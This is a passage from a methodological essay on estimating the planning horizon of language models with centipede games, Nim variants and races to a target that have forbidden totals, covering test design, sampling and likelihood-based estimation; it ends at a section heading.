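A single centipede game can't measure a horizon, but a comparison between two versions can if preferences and beliefs stay the same. For a language model, a researcher can state the goal in both prompts, for instance to collect as many coins as possible for itself, and describe the opponent as a program that sees the whole game and maximizes its own coins. The opponent's description rules out the level-k explanation, as long as the model accepts it. The researcher can then check whether the model takes at the last move of the original game. If it doesn't, it has not adopted the goal or has misread the payoffs.

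One useful change re-pairs the last two outcomes of the doubling game, as in the game between Ana and Ben.

| Outcome | Original coins, first and second player | Re-paired coins, first and second player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second player takes at move 6 | 32 and 64 × 2 = 128 | 32 and 64 |
| Nobody takes | 256 and 64 | 256 and 128 |

In the re-paired game, the second player does better by passing at move 6. Knowing this, a selfish first player should pass at move 5, and the same reasoning leads back to passing at move 1. Each player's possible payoffs are the same in both games, so their averages and midpoints don't change. A player whose foresight stops before move 6 therefore makes the same choice in both games. If an agent takes at move 3 in the original game but passes there in the re-paired game, it looks ahead at least four plies, to move 6. An agent that takes whenever it can would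 take at move 3 in both.

If an agent passes in both games, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have short foresight or may still be generous or doubtful despite the instructions.

Changing the length of the game helps with some of these cases. If a researcher adds two moves to the doubling game, a player with a foresight of three plies takes two moves later, because it first sees the end two moves later. A selfish player who foresees the whole game and expects good play still takes at move 1. Mantovani notes that people take later in longer games, other things being equal. The researcher should use payoffs that double rather than grow steadily, so that the valuation rule doesn't affect the result.

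The same agent should also play a race with an unfamiliar target and range. Suppose it reliably finds winning moves that require seven plies of lookahead, but passes at move 3 of the centipede game, where only four plies remain. Short lookahead is then an unlikely explanation for the pass, but still possible because an agent can look further ahead in one game than in another. If another agent takes at every move of the centipede game but can't find a three-ply win in the race, its equilibrium play probably comes from a habit of taking the larger share.

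## Adapting the games for language models

The students in these experiments had to work out how to win a race, but a language model may already know. The usual rule, to leave the opponent a multiple of *k* + 1 short of the target, is simple enough that the class in *A Math Circle in Third Grade* (2026) discovered it by playing with pebbles. Less familiar versions appear in mathematics benchmarks. In the sample question in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), players remove either 1 or 4 tokens, and the task is to count the starting pile sizes up to 2024 from which the second player can win. A model that has learned such rules can play perfectly without looking ahead, and giving the game an unusual set of moves may not prevent this.

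### How language models play Nim

Single-pile Nim is a race counted downwards, in which players take items from a pile and whoever takes the last one wins. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 20 positions from this game, with removals of 1 to 3 items. It also included 11 positions from Fibonacci Nim, where the first player may take any number of items short of the whole pile and each later move may take at most twice as many as the previous one.

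The table shows how often each model found the best move. In the "direct" columns, the model gave a reason and then its move. In the "strategy first" columns, it first restated the rules and wrote a general winning strategy, which then went into its prompt.

| Model | Nim, direct | Nim, strategy first | Fibonacci Nim, direct | Fibonacci Nim, strategy first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 98% | 33% | 44% |
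| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 100% | 33% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82% | 97% | 42% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 97% | 35% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99% | 99% | 42% | 42% |

GPT-4o mini's score in Nim rose from 75% to 100%, although nobody told it the strategy. Asking it to think step by step raised its score only to 84%. It probably remembered the rule, or else derived it when asked, and could then apply it to each position without any search. Fibonacci Nim's rule is harder and less familiar. Oh and colleagues report one average per game, not accuracy by distance from the end of the game, so readers can't derive a planning horizon from these figures.

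More recent models make very few mistakes. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested nine models on a version with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones. Players take any number of stones from one pile, and whoever takes the last stone loses. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 122B played perfectly. GPT-5 mini chose a best move 99.3% of the time, GPT-OSS 120B 98.0% and GPT-5 nano 95.5%.

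This game also has a short rule. The player to move is losing if the pile sizes, added in binary without carrying, sum to zero, except near the end when only piles of one are left.

To test whether the models relied on memory, Rada and Lisý disguised Nim. In one version players dimmed light bulbs, in another they added stones until the piles reached fixed sizes, and in a third they helped characters escape from a grid. Accuracy hardly changed, and the lowest score was 91.7%, for GPT-OSS 120B in the version with added stones. In that version, summaries of the reasoning traces mentioned Nim only 76% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 71% for GLM-5.2, yet both models played almost perfectly. Rada and Lisý take this as a sign that the models reason about each position and don't just recall an answer.

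The evidence for that is weak, because a model can use the rule without naming the game. More importantly, disguising the game doesn't change its solution. Rada and Lisý acknowledge that a model that recognizes the game can use a memorized strategy. Their Connect Four results also suggest caution. That game has no comparably short rule, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten games to a search program that sometimes makes mistakes.

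A model may also have learned only part of a rule. Villani, Daniels and colleagues found in *Installing and Obstructing Heuristics* that models trained on Nim can get stuck for a while on a coarser version of the remainder rule, and that the order of the training material can cause or prevent this. In the race to 21, for example, a coarser rule might be to leave any odd total. A model that chose at random among the odd totals it could reach would find 67% of the winning moves, twice as many as by guessing. An evaluator might mistake this for moderate lookahead, but the model would do equally well at totals of 2 and 14, whereas a player that looks only a few moves ahead gets better as the target approaches.

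### Forbidding 17

Changing the solution is a better remedy than disguising the game. Suppose the race to 21 has an extra rule that nobody may land on 17. A player at 16 can then move only to 18 or 19, and the opponent wins from either. So 16 is a losing position, and counting back by fours gives the other losing positions, 12, 8, 4 and 0. Since the game starts at 0, the second player can now force a win.

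| Total before the move | Move under the usual rule | Correct move with 17 forbidden | Plies needed to see that it wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 or 15 | to 17, which is illegal | to 16 | 3 |
| 13 | none | to 16 | 3 |
| 10 or 11 | to 13 | to 12 | 5 |
| 9 | none | to 12 | 5 |
| 6 or 7 | to 9 | to 8 | 7 |
| 5 | none | to 8 | 7 |
| 2 or 3 | to 5 | to 4 | 9 |
| 1 | none | to 4 | 9 |

The usual rule fails at every total in the table. At 10, a model that follows it adds 3 and loses to good play, while one that accounts for the forbidden total adds 2. Forbidding a total doesn't make the game deeper, because the number of plies needed at each distance from the target stays the same.

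A model can still solve this game by working back from 21, which counts as looking ahead. The forbidden total only stops the model from finding the right move without considering consequences.

### Why one forbidden total is not enough

The new losing positions are all multiples of 4. People usually learn the strategy for a pile of items, which is to leave a multiple of 4. A model that mistakenly applies this strategy to the running total will play the modified race perfectly. So will a model that mistakenly plays as if whoever reaches 21 loses, since 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0 are losing positions in that version too.

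Even without these coincidences, a single block leaves most of the race regular. Once a model has worked out that 16 is a losing position, it can subtract fours to find the others. Adding more evenly spaced blocks doesn't help much. If the rules forbid 17, 12, 7 and 2, the losing positions are 16, 11, 6 and 1, and the model can subtract fives instead.

Irregular blocks remove these shortcuts. If the rules forbid 17, 10 and 8, the losing positions become 16, 12, 7 and 3, which no single remainder describes. Forbidding 10 has no effect, because a good player never needs to land there, so a model has to work out which blocks matter and can't just shift the usual rule by one for each forbidden total.

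With rules like these, a researcher should have a program solve every instance by backward induction. The program should also check that players always have a legal move, because a player who can add at most 3 would be stuck just below three forbidden totals in a row. Finally, it should calculate the move given by the usual rule, the pile version and the "last player loses" version, so that the researcher can choose totals where all three differ from the correct move.

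Formulas are risky even for published games. *A Subtraction Nim with a Pass* (Larsson, Manabe and Miyadera, 2026) studies a game in which players may remove 2, 4*n* or 4*n* + 2 stones. The formula for *n* = 3 and above does not hold for *n* = 1 or 2. If the players may also pass once per game, the values that determine who wins start repeating only after a pile size of 12*n* + 8.

Fibonacci Nim shows how a formula can distort a score. In this game, a player can win by writing the pile size as a sum of non-adjacent Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on) and removing as many stones as the smallest number in the sum. Oh and colleagues give this rule, but their table of strategies also says to reduce the pile to the nearest smaller Fibonacci number. With 20 stones, that means taking 7 and leaving 13, and the opponent can then take all 13 and win. With 17 stones, taking either 1 or 4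 wins, so a scorer who accepted only the smallest number in the sum would count a winning move as a mistake.

### Prizes and claims without money

Nobody appears to have published a study in which language models play a race with an intermediate prize, with or without claims. Researchers have tended to choose other games, such as the centipede games with 6 and 10 decision nodes in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). In these games, a model's preferences are hard to separate from its lookahead.

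Mantovani's design needs three changes before a model can play it. The most obvious concerns payment, because a model's only reason to treat points as valuable is the prompt. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed 12 published experiments and found that four described a hypothetical incentive, two did so for some tasks, and six did not. For the race, the prompt should say that the model's goal is to collect as many points as possible on average, and that the opponent's points don't count.

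A researcher can check whether the model accepts this goal by giving it a choice that needs no lookahead. For example, the researcher puts the 30-point prize at 64, keeps the 100-point prize at 66, and starts the model at 62. The model can take either prize at once, and if it takes the smaller one, the opponent will take the larger. A model that moves to 64 either has misread the prizes or is not trying to maximize its points, so its other choices are weak evidence of its horizon.

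In this game too, the remembered rule can recommend the same move as the equilibrium, as it does from 30, where both recommend 31. A researcher can separate the two by forbidding 44 and 52. The losing positions for the large prize then become 59, 51, 43, 36, 29, 22, 15, 8 and 1, while those for the small prize at 40 stay the same. Each explanation then predicts a different move from 28.

| Player at 28 | Move |
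| --- | --- |
| Looks 3 to 9 plies ahead | to 33, which secures the small prize |
| Looks at least 11 plies ahead and expects good play | to 29, which secures the large prize |
| Follows the usual rule and ignores the forbidden totals | to 31 |
| Allows for 52 but overlooks 44 | to 30 |

Placing the small prize at 36 instead of 40 gives a useful control. The prompt is just as long, but a move to 29 now secures both prizes, and a player needs to look only three plies ahead to see that it secures the small one. If a model chooses 33 when the prize is at 40 and 29 when it is at 36, short lookahead is a good explanation. If it misses 29 in both versions, the cause is probably something else, such as poor arithmetic or a horizon of less than three plies.

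Claims are easy to collect by having the model report, with each move, whether it is claiming the small prize, the large prize, both or neither. The program stores the claim, refuses to let the model withdraw it, and never passes it to the opponent. The prompt should give the fine as 20 points throughout, to avoid the inconsistency in Mantovani's thesis. His argument about claims still holds at 28. Moving to 33 and claiming only the small prize is never the best plan for a player who maximizes average points, because the chance of a later mistake by the opponent would have to be both above 77% and below 61%.

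However, asking about the large prize at every turn could make a model think further ahead. A researcher can detect this by asking for claims in only half of the samples. If the model moves to 29 more often in that half, the question has changed its behaviour.

### Changing the depth and little else

The easiest way to make a race deeper is to make it longer, but that also changes other things. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows* describes agents that learned Nim by playing against themselves. They could do well on small boards, but their predictions became almost random as the boards grew. These agents were not language models, but a language model that has learned patterns from small examples could fail in the same way. A researcher might then mistake its failure in longer races for a short horizon.

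The following four races keep most features constant. Players add 1 to 6, and the model always starts at 40.

| Target | Forbidden totals | Losing positions from 42 upwards | Correct move | Move under the usual rule | Plies needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 58 | 43 and 51 | 42, 50 | add 2 | add 4 | 5 |
| 65 | 50 and 58 | 42, 49, 57 | add 2 | add 4 | 7 |
| 72 | 57 and 65 | 42, 49, 56, 64 | add 2 | add 4 | 9 |
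| 79 | 64 and 72 | 42, 49, 56, 63, 71 | add 2 | add 4 | 11 |

The prompts have the same wording and length, and every target and forbidden total has two digits. The correct answer is the same in each race, and so is the wrong answer that the usual rule gives. To detect a model that always adds 2, the researcher can also start the model at 38, 39 and 41, where it should add 4, 3 and 1.

Working back from 79 still takes more steps than working back from 58, which is unavoidable because the test measures those steps. But a researcher can check whether the model can read the rules and do the final sum by using a separate set of prompts that list the losing positions, explain what they are, and ask for a move. Errors on these prompts aren't caused by a failure to look ahead. If they are as common as errors in the main test, the main test hasn't measured how far ahead the model reasons.

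### Setting up the run

The prompt should state exactly how the game ends, unless the researcher is testing how a model handles a hidden game length. It should give the target and state that the player who reaches it wins and that no player may go past it or land on a forbidden total. A model that misses any of these rules will make mistakes even when it could win in one move. A model that plays as if the last player to move loses will show a different pattern of errors, because its moves will be correct for that version of the game.

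Comprehension questions can find such problems before the test begins. They are standard in experiments with people, but Wang and colleagues found that nearly all the published experiments with language models left them out. For the modified race to 21, an experimenter could ask which totals a player may move to from 15, and who wins when the total reaches 21. To avoid giving the model practice at the task itself, the experimenter should not ask about the best move, and the model should answer the questions in a separate conversation from the test.

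**Starting positions.** When a model plays whole games, its opponent largely determines which positions it meets. Rada and Lisý used a perfect opponent in Nim, starting from heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, where the player who moves first loses against perfect play. A model therefore never had a winning move in the half of its games where it moved first, and in the other half it met no more winning positions after its first mistake. Judging by the confidence intervals, each model's score rests on only about 150 moves from 100 games.

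Starting the model at chosen totals avoids this and gives the same number of decisions at every depth. Runs of whole games give very uneven numbers of scored moves, with the fewest for the weakest models. The prompt should state that the game starts at the chosen total. Otherwise the model might infer that the opponent has already made mistakes, which would make a gamble on both prizes more attractive.

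**Conversations.** Each decision should have its own conversation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SAGE* that irrelevant history caused most of the variation in a language-model agent's decisions in a small poker game. Wang and colleagues found that putting 25 economic decisions into one prompt made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B choose less consistently, but did not affect GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. If a conversation does contain several positions, the researcher should shuffle their order. A model that does better on the same position when it comes later has been learning, or copying its earlier answers.

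A fixed program makes a better opponent than another language model, whose play may vary from one game to the next. Oh and colleagues used GPT-4o as the opponent in their full games, although it missed about 5% of the best moves in their Nim positions. A player could therefore make a mistake against it and still win.

The researcher also has to decide what to tell the model about its opponent. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a game won by whoever guesses closest to a fraction of the average guess. Most of the models changed their guesses depending on how sophisticated their opponents were said to be. Such changes can be sensible in the race with an intermediate prize, so every prompt should describe the opponent the same way, for instance as a program that maximizes its own points and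 never makes a mistake. In the plain race, the winning move is the same against any opponent, so if a new description changes the model's accuracy, it has affected something other than the model's beliefs about its opponent, perhaps how much effort the model makes.

It is safest to have the model answer with a number rather than a lettered option. When Wang and colleagues switched from open answers to multiple choice, all four of their models gave significantly different answers in about half of the behavioural games. The answer instructions also have to match the rules. In the Nim template that Oh and colleagues print, a variable sets the largest allowed move in the rules, but the answer instructions always specify a number between 1 and 3. Anyone who reused the template with a larger range would have to change the instructions too, or the data would contain hardly any moves above 3.

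Illegal moves need their own category in the results. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 experiments, of which only four reported how many answers were invalid. In a race with forbidden totals, the choice of illegal move can help explain the error. A model that repeatedly moves to 17 from 14 and 15 is probably following the usual rule, while one that names a different illegal total each time may not understand the task.

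**Wording.** A few versions of the prompt should describe the same race in different terms, such as climbing stairs or filling a tank. When Rada and Lisý turned tic-tac-toe into a story about crossing a river, without changing the game tree, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 70.3% and Qwen 3.5's from 94.9% to 72.1%. A researcher who used only the river version might have attributed the lower accuracy to a short horizon.

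Disguising a game also makes the model reason at greater length. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote about 4,800 tokens (short pieces of text) per move in ordinary Nim and 8,200 in the story version. If the researcher limits output, a longer description may cause the model to run out of tokens before it finishes. Signs of this are answers that break off early and errors concentrated in the longest reasoning traces.

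**Reasoning effort.** Many models have a setting that controls how much they write before answering, and it affects their results. When Rada and Lisý raised GPT-5 mini's effort from low to high on tic-tac-toe, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 92.2% and its output grew from about 350 to 1,900 tokens per move. Oh and colleagues tested two small Qwen3 models on four single-pile games with thinking mode on and off. Judging from their figures, the 4B model won about two-thirds as often with thinking off as with it on, and the 1.7B model only about a quarter as often.

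A horizon therefore applies to a model at a particular setting. The researcher should test at least two settings and record how many tokens the model uses for each move. If one model appears to look further ahead than another but also writes five times as much, the researcher should repeat the comparison with similar amounts of output.

A model that can run code could solve any of these races with a few lines of Python. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent can achieve in practice should probably let it use its normal tools, but the result then shows that the model can write a solver, which can look ahead to the end of the race. To measure the model's own lookahead, the researcher should turn code execution off and say so in the results. If someone leaves it on by accident, accuracy will be close to 100% at every depth, and the program will appear in the logs.

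**Repeated samples.** A single answer to each prompt is not enough, because a model may choose differently when given the same prompt again. The variation depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Of the experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, five used a temperature of 1, three used 0, and others used 0.7 or tried several values. At 0, the answers to one prompt will be nearly identical, so a hundred of them may produce a very narrow confidence interval while containing little more information than one.

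The researcher should keep the whole distribution of moves, not just the most common one. Oh and colleagues took 20 samples per position in Fibonacci Nim and then let copies of the model debate the answer. When one move made up more than half of the initial samples, debate made it even more common, whether it was right or wrong. A majority vote would likewise hide the difference between a model that always adds 4 at 40 and one that adds 4 slightly more often than 2.

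A fixed number of samples is usually better spread over many instances than concentrated on a few. Twenty samples from each of 30 races reveal more about lookahead than 600 samples from one race, whose particular numbers may suit the model. The file should record which samples came from the same race, because the statistical fit has to treat them as related.

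## Estimating the horizon from the moves

A race test produces a list of starting totals and the model's move from each. The simplest summary is an error curve, which plots the error rate against the number of plies the correct move requires. The table gives one for people playing Rampal's 13-item game, showing how often they made a mistake when they could have forced a win.

| Items left | Plies to the end under correct play | Trained group, first three rounds | Newcomers, first three mixed rounds | Whole session |
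| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 12 | 6 | 45.5% | 34.8% | 21.0% |
| 6 to 8 | 4 | 21.7% | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 3.5% | 0% | 0.8% |

With six or more items left, a player who guesses is wrong two-thirds of the time. The trained group's first-round figures therefore match what we would see if players guessed on 68% of moves with 10 to 12 items left and 33% with 6 to 8. But we can't tell from the curve who was guessing. With 10 to 12 items left, perhaps two-thirds of the players couldn't see six plies ahead and the rest could, or perhaps every player found the answer about a third of the time.

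### Curves to expect

The four matched races from the previous section all start at 40 and need 5, 7, 9 or 11 plies. The next table gives the error rates different players would have in these races. Every player except the one who works back from the target chooses at random on one move in five.

| Player | 5 plies | 7 plies | 9 plies | 11 plies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks 7 plies ahead | 16% | 17% | 83% | 83% |
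| Solves the whole game | 16% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Works back from the target, with a 10% chance of a mistake at each step | 15% | 23% | 29% | 34% |
| Follows the usual rule and ignores forbidden totals | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Moves at random | 80% | 83% | 83% | 83% |

(The first column is slightly lower because the rules of the race to 58 forbid 43, which leaves only five legal moves.)

A fixed horizon produces a sudden jump in errors. A gradual rise suggests mistakes that accumulate during the calculation, or a mixture of different horizons. An error rate well above chance at every depth suggests a wrong rule.

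Mantovani preferred to measure the horizon by the last error before a prize. This measure is easy to understand, but it treats every slip as a limit on foresight. Suppose a model solves the whole game but chooses at random on one move in five, and it faces one position at each of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 plies from the prize. It will make at least one error in 60% of such tests, and each time the measure will underestimate its horizon. With two positions at each depth, this would happen in 84% of tests, so collecting more data makes the measure worse.

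The order in which a model pursues the two prizes is more useful if the researcher chooses the positions. In the race to 66 with 44 and 52 forbidden and a small prize at 40, a player at 21 can secure the small prize by moving to 26 or the large one by moving to 22. Seeing the small prize takes 5 plies, and seeing the large one takes 13. From 28, the corresponding moves are to 33 and 29, and seeing the prizes takes 3 and 11 plies. A player with a horizon of 11 plies should therefore go for the small prize from 21 but the large one from 28. A player with a horizon of 7 plies goes for the small prize from both positions, and a player who sees the whole game and expects good play goes for the large prize from both.

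### The likelihood of a set of moves

Estimating a horizon requires the probability of the observed moves under each possible value of *K*, the number of plies the model looks ahead. For each position, a program solves the game tree restricted to *K* plies and lists the best moves. If *K* plies are too few to determine the winner after several of the moves, the program lists all of those moves. The lists for the race to 65, where players may not land on 50 or 58, are as follows.

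| Horizon | From 36 | From 40 | From 41 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 plies or fewer | any legal move | any legal move | any legal move |
| 6 plies | any legal move | to 41 or 42 | to 42 |
| 7 plies or more | to 42 | to 42 | to 42 |

At 41, six plies are enough to rule out every other move.

The model must also allow for error. Suppose the agent picks from the list with probability 1 − *e* and otherwise chooses at random among all the legal moves. If *b* moves are on the list and *n* moves are legal, each listed move has probability (1 − *e*)/*b* + *e*/*n*, and every other legal move has probability *e*/*n*. Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed moves gives the likelihood of that combination of *K* and *e*. The researcher calculates this likelihood for every horizon in the test and a range of values of *e*, then finds the combination with the highest likelihood.

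Some models will not look ahead at all, so the comparison should also include types that don't. One type follows the usual rule but makes random choices at rate *e*, and another always moves at random. It's best to use the same *e* for every type except the random one, since a long-horizon player with an *e* of 1 is identical to a random player.

A language model may also use different methods on different occasions. A mixture model gives each type a share of the data and estimates the shares. Suppose two prompts each produce ten moves from 28, and half of all the moves go to 29 and half to 33. If each prompt produces five of each, the language model is probably switching methods between samples. If one prompt always produces 29 and the other always produces 33, the wording determines the method. To fit the first pattern, the researcher averages the types' probabilities for each move. To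 fit the second, the researcher multiplies each type's probabilities for all the moves from one prompt, then averages the products across types.

Klein Teeselink and colleagues estimated that 41% of decisions reflected limited foresight. Because they observed only one decision per contestant, they could not tell whether 41% of contestants always looked one contestant ahead or every contestant did so with a probability of 41%. With language models, repeated sampling can distinguish between these two possibilities.

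### Ten moves and odds of six billion to one

Suppose a model moves from 28 ten times in the two-prize race. It chooses the short-horizon move (to 33) eight times, the long-horizon move (to 29) once, and another move once. All six moves are legal. With *e* at 0.2, each type makes its favoured move with probability 0.8 + 0.2/6, or 0.833, and each of the other five with probability 0.2/6, or 0.033.

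Each of the eight moves to 33 is therefore 25 times as likely under the short horizon as under the long one. The move to 29 is 25 times as likely under the long horizon, and the remaining move is equally likely under both. The likelihood ratio is 25⁸ / 25 = 25⁷, or about 6 billion to one in favour of the short horizon.

The ratio of 6 billion is partly due to fixing *e* at 0.2. If each horizon can have its own *e*, the best value is 0.24 for the short horizon and 1, which means random play, for the long one. The ratio then drops to about 16,000. Most of the 6 billion therefore reflects how badly the data fit a player with a long horizon who rarely errs. The data also fit a random player badly, but much less so.

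The more serious problem is that all ten moves come from one position and one prompt. Multiplying their probabilities assumes they are independent tests of the model's horizon, but something particular to that prompt could affect all ten. For example, the model might favor adding 5, or the wording might emphasize the small prize. With a thousand more samples, we could estimate precisely what the model does with this prompt, but we would learn nothing about what it does at 21. As a rough correction, if samples from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, ten of them contain about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Multiplying the logarithm of the ratio by 0.18 reduces the ratio from 6 billion to about 60.

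A better approach is to test many positions and resample them. Suppose the data consist of 20 samples from each of 30 races, with one starting position per race. The researcher draws 30 races at random, allowing repeats, and includes all 20 samples each time a race is drawn. They then estimate the horizon from this new data set. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates gives an interval for the horizon. Each draw should keep the original number of races at each depth, since otherwise some of the new data sets would contain hardly any long races. If a race has several starting positions, they should be drawn together.

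The evidence for a short horizon would be much better if the ten moves had come from ten different races, though about one resample in 300 would still fail to favour it. That would be strong evidence, but much weaker than a ratio of 6 billion to one. With a single race, every resample is identical, so the interval has zero width and doesn't measure how certain the estimate is.

### Telling neighbouring horizons apart

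A position helps to distinguish two horizons only if they predict different moves there. In the race to 65, horizons of three and five plies make the same prediction at all three totals in the table, so no amount of data from those totals can separate them. Horizons of six and seven plies predict the same move from 41 but not from 36 or 40.

Some positions are also more informative than others. If the true horizon is seven plies and *e* is 0.2, reaching odds of 100 to 1 against a horizon of six takes, on average, about ten independent samples from a total of 40, but only four or five from 36. However, a model that always adds 6 also makes the right move from 36, so the test needs other totals too.

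The lists of best moves above assume that the model treats all undecided positions alike. A researcher can make a second set of lists for a model that evaluates those positions as if the remaining moves were random, and repeat the fit. If the estimate changes, the researcher should report both figures.

### When errors look like short lookahead

A model can also appear short-sighted because it makes mistakes while working through the whole game. Suppose that in the four matched races it works back from the target, but has a 30% chance of a mistake at each step, after which it moves at random. Its error rates are then 41%, 55%, 63% and 69%. Fixing *e* at 0.2 gives a best-fitting horizon of five plies. Letting *e* vary gives a best-fitting horizon of at least eleven plies, with an *e* of about 0.7. Neither fit describes well a model that looks all the way to the end but calculates unreliably.

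The solution is to include a type whose errors increase with depth. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) develops a model of this kind, which resembles quantal response except that the precision of a player's reasoning shrinks by a constant factor, γ, with each further step. If γ is 0.5, precision at the fifth step is a sixteenth of its value at the first. If γ is 1, precision stays the same and the model reduces to agent quantal response.

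They tested the model by fitting it to part of the data and predicting the rest. For McKelvey and Palfrey's centipede games, its average prediction error was 0.469 with four moves and 0.350 with six, compared with 0.606 and 1.120 for quantal response and 1.774 and 1.950 for level-k. A model in which reasoning gradually becomes less reliable thus predicted people's moves better than one in which it is equally reliable at every step. The comparison did not include a model in which foresight stops abruptly, so it doesn't show whether people's foresight stops that way or fades gradually.

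Payoffs can have a similar effect. In *Noisy Foresight*, Chakraborty and Kendall (2022) gave people decisions that required them to predict only their own future choices. In the best-fitting model, people expect to make more mistakes when their future options have similar payoffs. Someone like that might ignore a distant consequence because the choices leading to it look nearly equal in value, not because it is too far away.

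In the two-prize race, changing the size of the small prize can help separate these explanations. At 28, a model that looks 3 to 9 plies ahead should go for the small prize whether it is worth 30 points or 5, because the large prize looks undecided either way. A model that looks far enough ahead to reach the large prize but expects many later mistakes must weigh a fairly safe 30 points against a better chance of 100, so it should be more willing to move to 29 when the small prize is worth only 5.

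### Testing the method on simulated agents

A researcher should check that the method can recover known horizons before using it on a language model. They write a program that looks exactly *K* plies ahead and chooses a random move with probability *e*, and have it play the same positions the language model will face, with the same number of samples. They then estimate the program's horizon from its moves alone. Repeating this a few hundred times for each value of *K* shows how often the estimate is right and which horizons the method confuses. If it often confuses horizons of five and six plies, the researcher should add positions that distinguish them or report "five or six".

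The simulations should also include agents that break the assumptions, such as one that follows the usual rule, one that always adds the same number, one that values positions by imagining random play, and one that makes a mistake at 30% of the steps. If the method gives the last agent a horizon of five plies with a narrow interval, it will do the same for a language model that calculates unreliably.

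The researcher should also check the 95% intervals by running the whole procedure on many simulated agents, each with a horizon that varies from prompt to prompt. This variation makes their samples correlated, like those of a real model. About 95% of the intervals should contain their agent's average horizon. If far fewer do, the procedure is usually treating samples from the same prompt as independent.

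### Comparing limited foresight with its rivals

Economists have used likelihoods to compare theories of how people play, and the results depend heavily on the details of each theory. Rampal's limited-foresight model fit the data better than level-k and quantal response in both of his experiments, by a much wider margin in the second.

Most of limited foresight's advantage over level-k comes from how the two models treat mistakes. Rampal's main version of level-k leaves out level-0 players, the only ones who would miss a forced win. To fit the first experiment, it has to treat about 27% of games between newcomers as random, compared with 7% for limited foresight. When Rampal allowed some players to be at level 0 in the second experiment, the log-likelihood of level-k rose from −1111.9 to −969.9. Limited foresight's lead shrank from 168 to 26 and was no longer significant at the 5% level (*p*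 = 0.079). The remaining gap is informative because a level-0 player makes as many mistakes near the end as at the beginning, and Rampal's players did not.

Quantal response did badly in the second experiment partly because it doesn't allow practised players to learn from their opponent's result against the computer. This limitation is unrelated to lookahead. In the first experiment, where players didn't have to infer their opponent's experience, the two models were much closer. Over all eight mixed rounds, the log-likelihoods were −2293 for limited foresight, −2305 for quantal response and −2325 for level-k.

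The significance tests in the first experiment also call for some caution. Rampal used Vuong tests, which check whether one model's advantage over another is consistent enough across observations to rule out chance. A standard Vuong test treats observations as independent, but the 231 observations here come from 77 pairs in each of three rounds, so every player appears three times.

Rampal's model also gives little information about how many plies people look ahead, because it has only three types. The most short-sighted type sees nothing beyond its own move. The other two play perfectly once the order of moves is settled, and differ only in whether they understand the advantage of moving second. The model has no separate type for a player who reliably looks four plies ahead in the 13-item game but not six. In the second experiment, the estimated shares were 12% for the most short-sighted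 type, 38% for the middle one and 50% for players who see the whole game.

Klein Teeselink and colleagues report how well quantal response fits the game-show decisions and how much limited foresight and omission bias each improve that fit. They did not fit a level-k model. The table covers 14,559 decisions. AIC measures fit and penalizes extra parameters, and the Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what the contestant did. Lower is better for both.

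| Model | Log-likelihood | AIC | Brier score, first contestant's difficult decisions | Brier score, second contestant's difficult decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantal response | −1,964 | 3,930 | 0.176 | 0.173 |
| With omission bias | −1,843 | 3,689 | 0.132 | 0.185 |
| With limited foresight | −1,794 | 3,593 | 0.120 | 0.174 |
| With both | −1,794 | 3,593 | 0.120 | 0.174 |

Adding limited foresight improved the model's fit by a wide margin, and limited foresight fit clearly better than omission bias (*Z* = 6.86 in a Vuong test). Adding omission bias as well made no significant difference (*p* = 0.212). This is stronger evidence than Rampal's for a particular depth of lookahead, because the short-sighted type looks exactly one contestant ahead.

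The share of decisions with limited foresight is less certain than its standard error implies. The standard error gives a range of about 36% to 46%, but the estimate falls to 32% if contestants are assumed to ignore the bonus prizes, and rises to 50% if they are assumed to be very averse to risk or to value the main prizes at half the retail price. Klein Teeselink and colleagues also mention explanations they did not model, such as contestants underestimating how well their rivals will play.

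Their results also show that the share of choices a model predicts correctly can be a misleading way to judge it. For the first contestant's difficult decisions, quantal response and exact equilibrium play both predict 72.9% of choices correctly. But quantal response has a better Brier score, 0.176 compared with 0.271, because it assigns more realistic probabilities to contestants' mistakes.

Researchers can make the same kind of comparison for language models. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) fitted behavioural models to 90,000 rock-paper-scissors choices from each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, and judged each behavioural model by how well it predicted data it had not been fitted to. Rock-paper-scissors has no game tree, so their results don't give a planning horizon, but the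 method would work for races. Researchers should hold out whole races, because a behavioural model fitted to ten samples from a prompt can predict the next ten without explaining them. Even good predictions don't prove that a language model reasons the way the behavioural model describes, as Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge for their own results.

### Reporting the result

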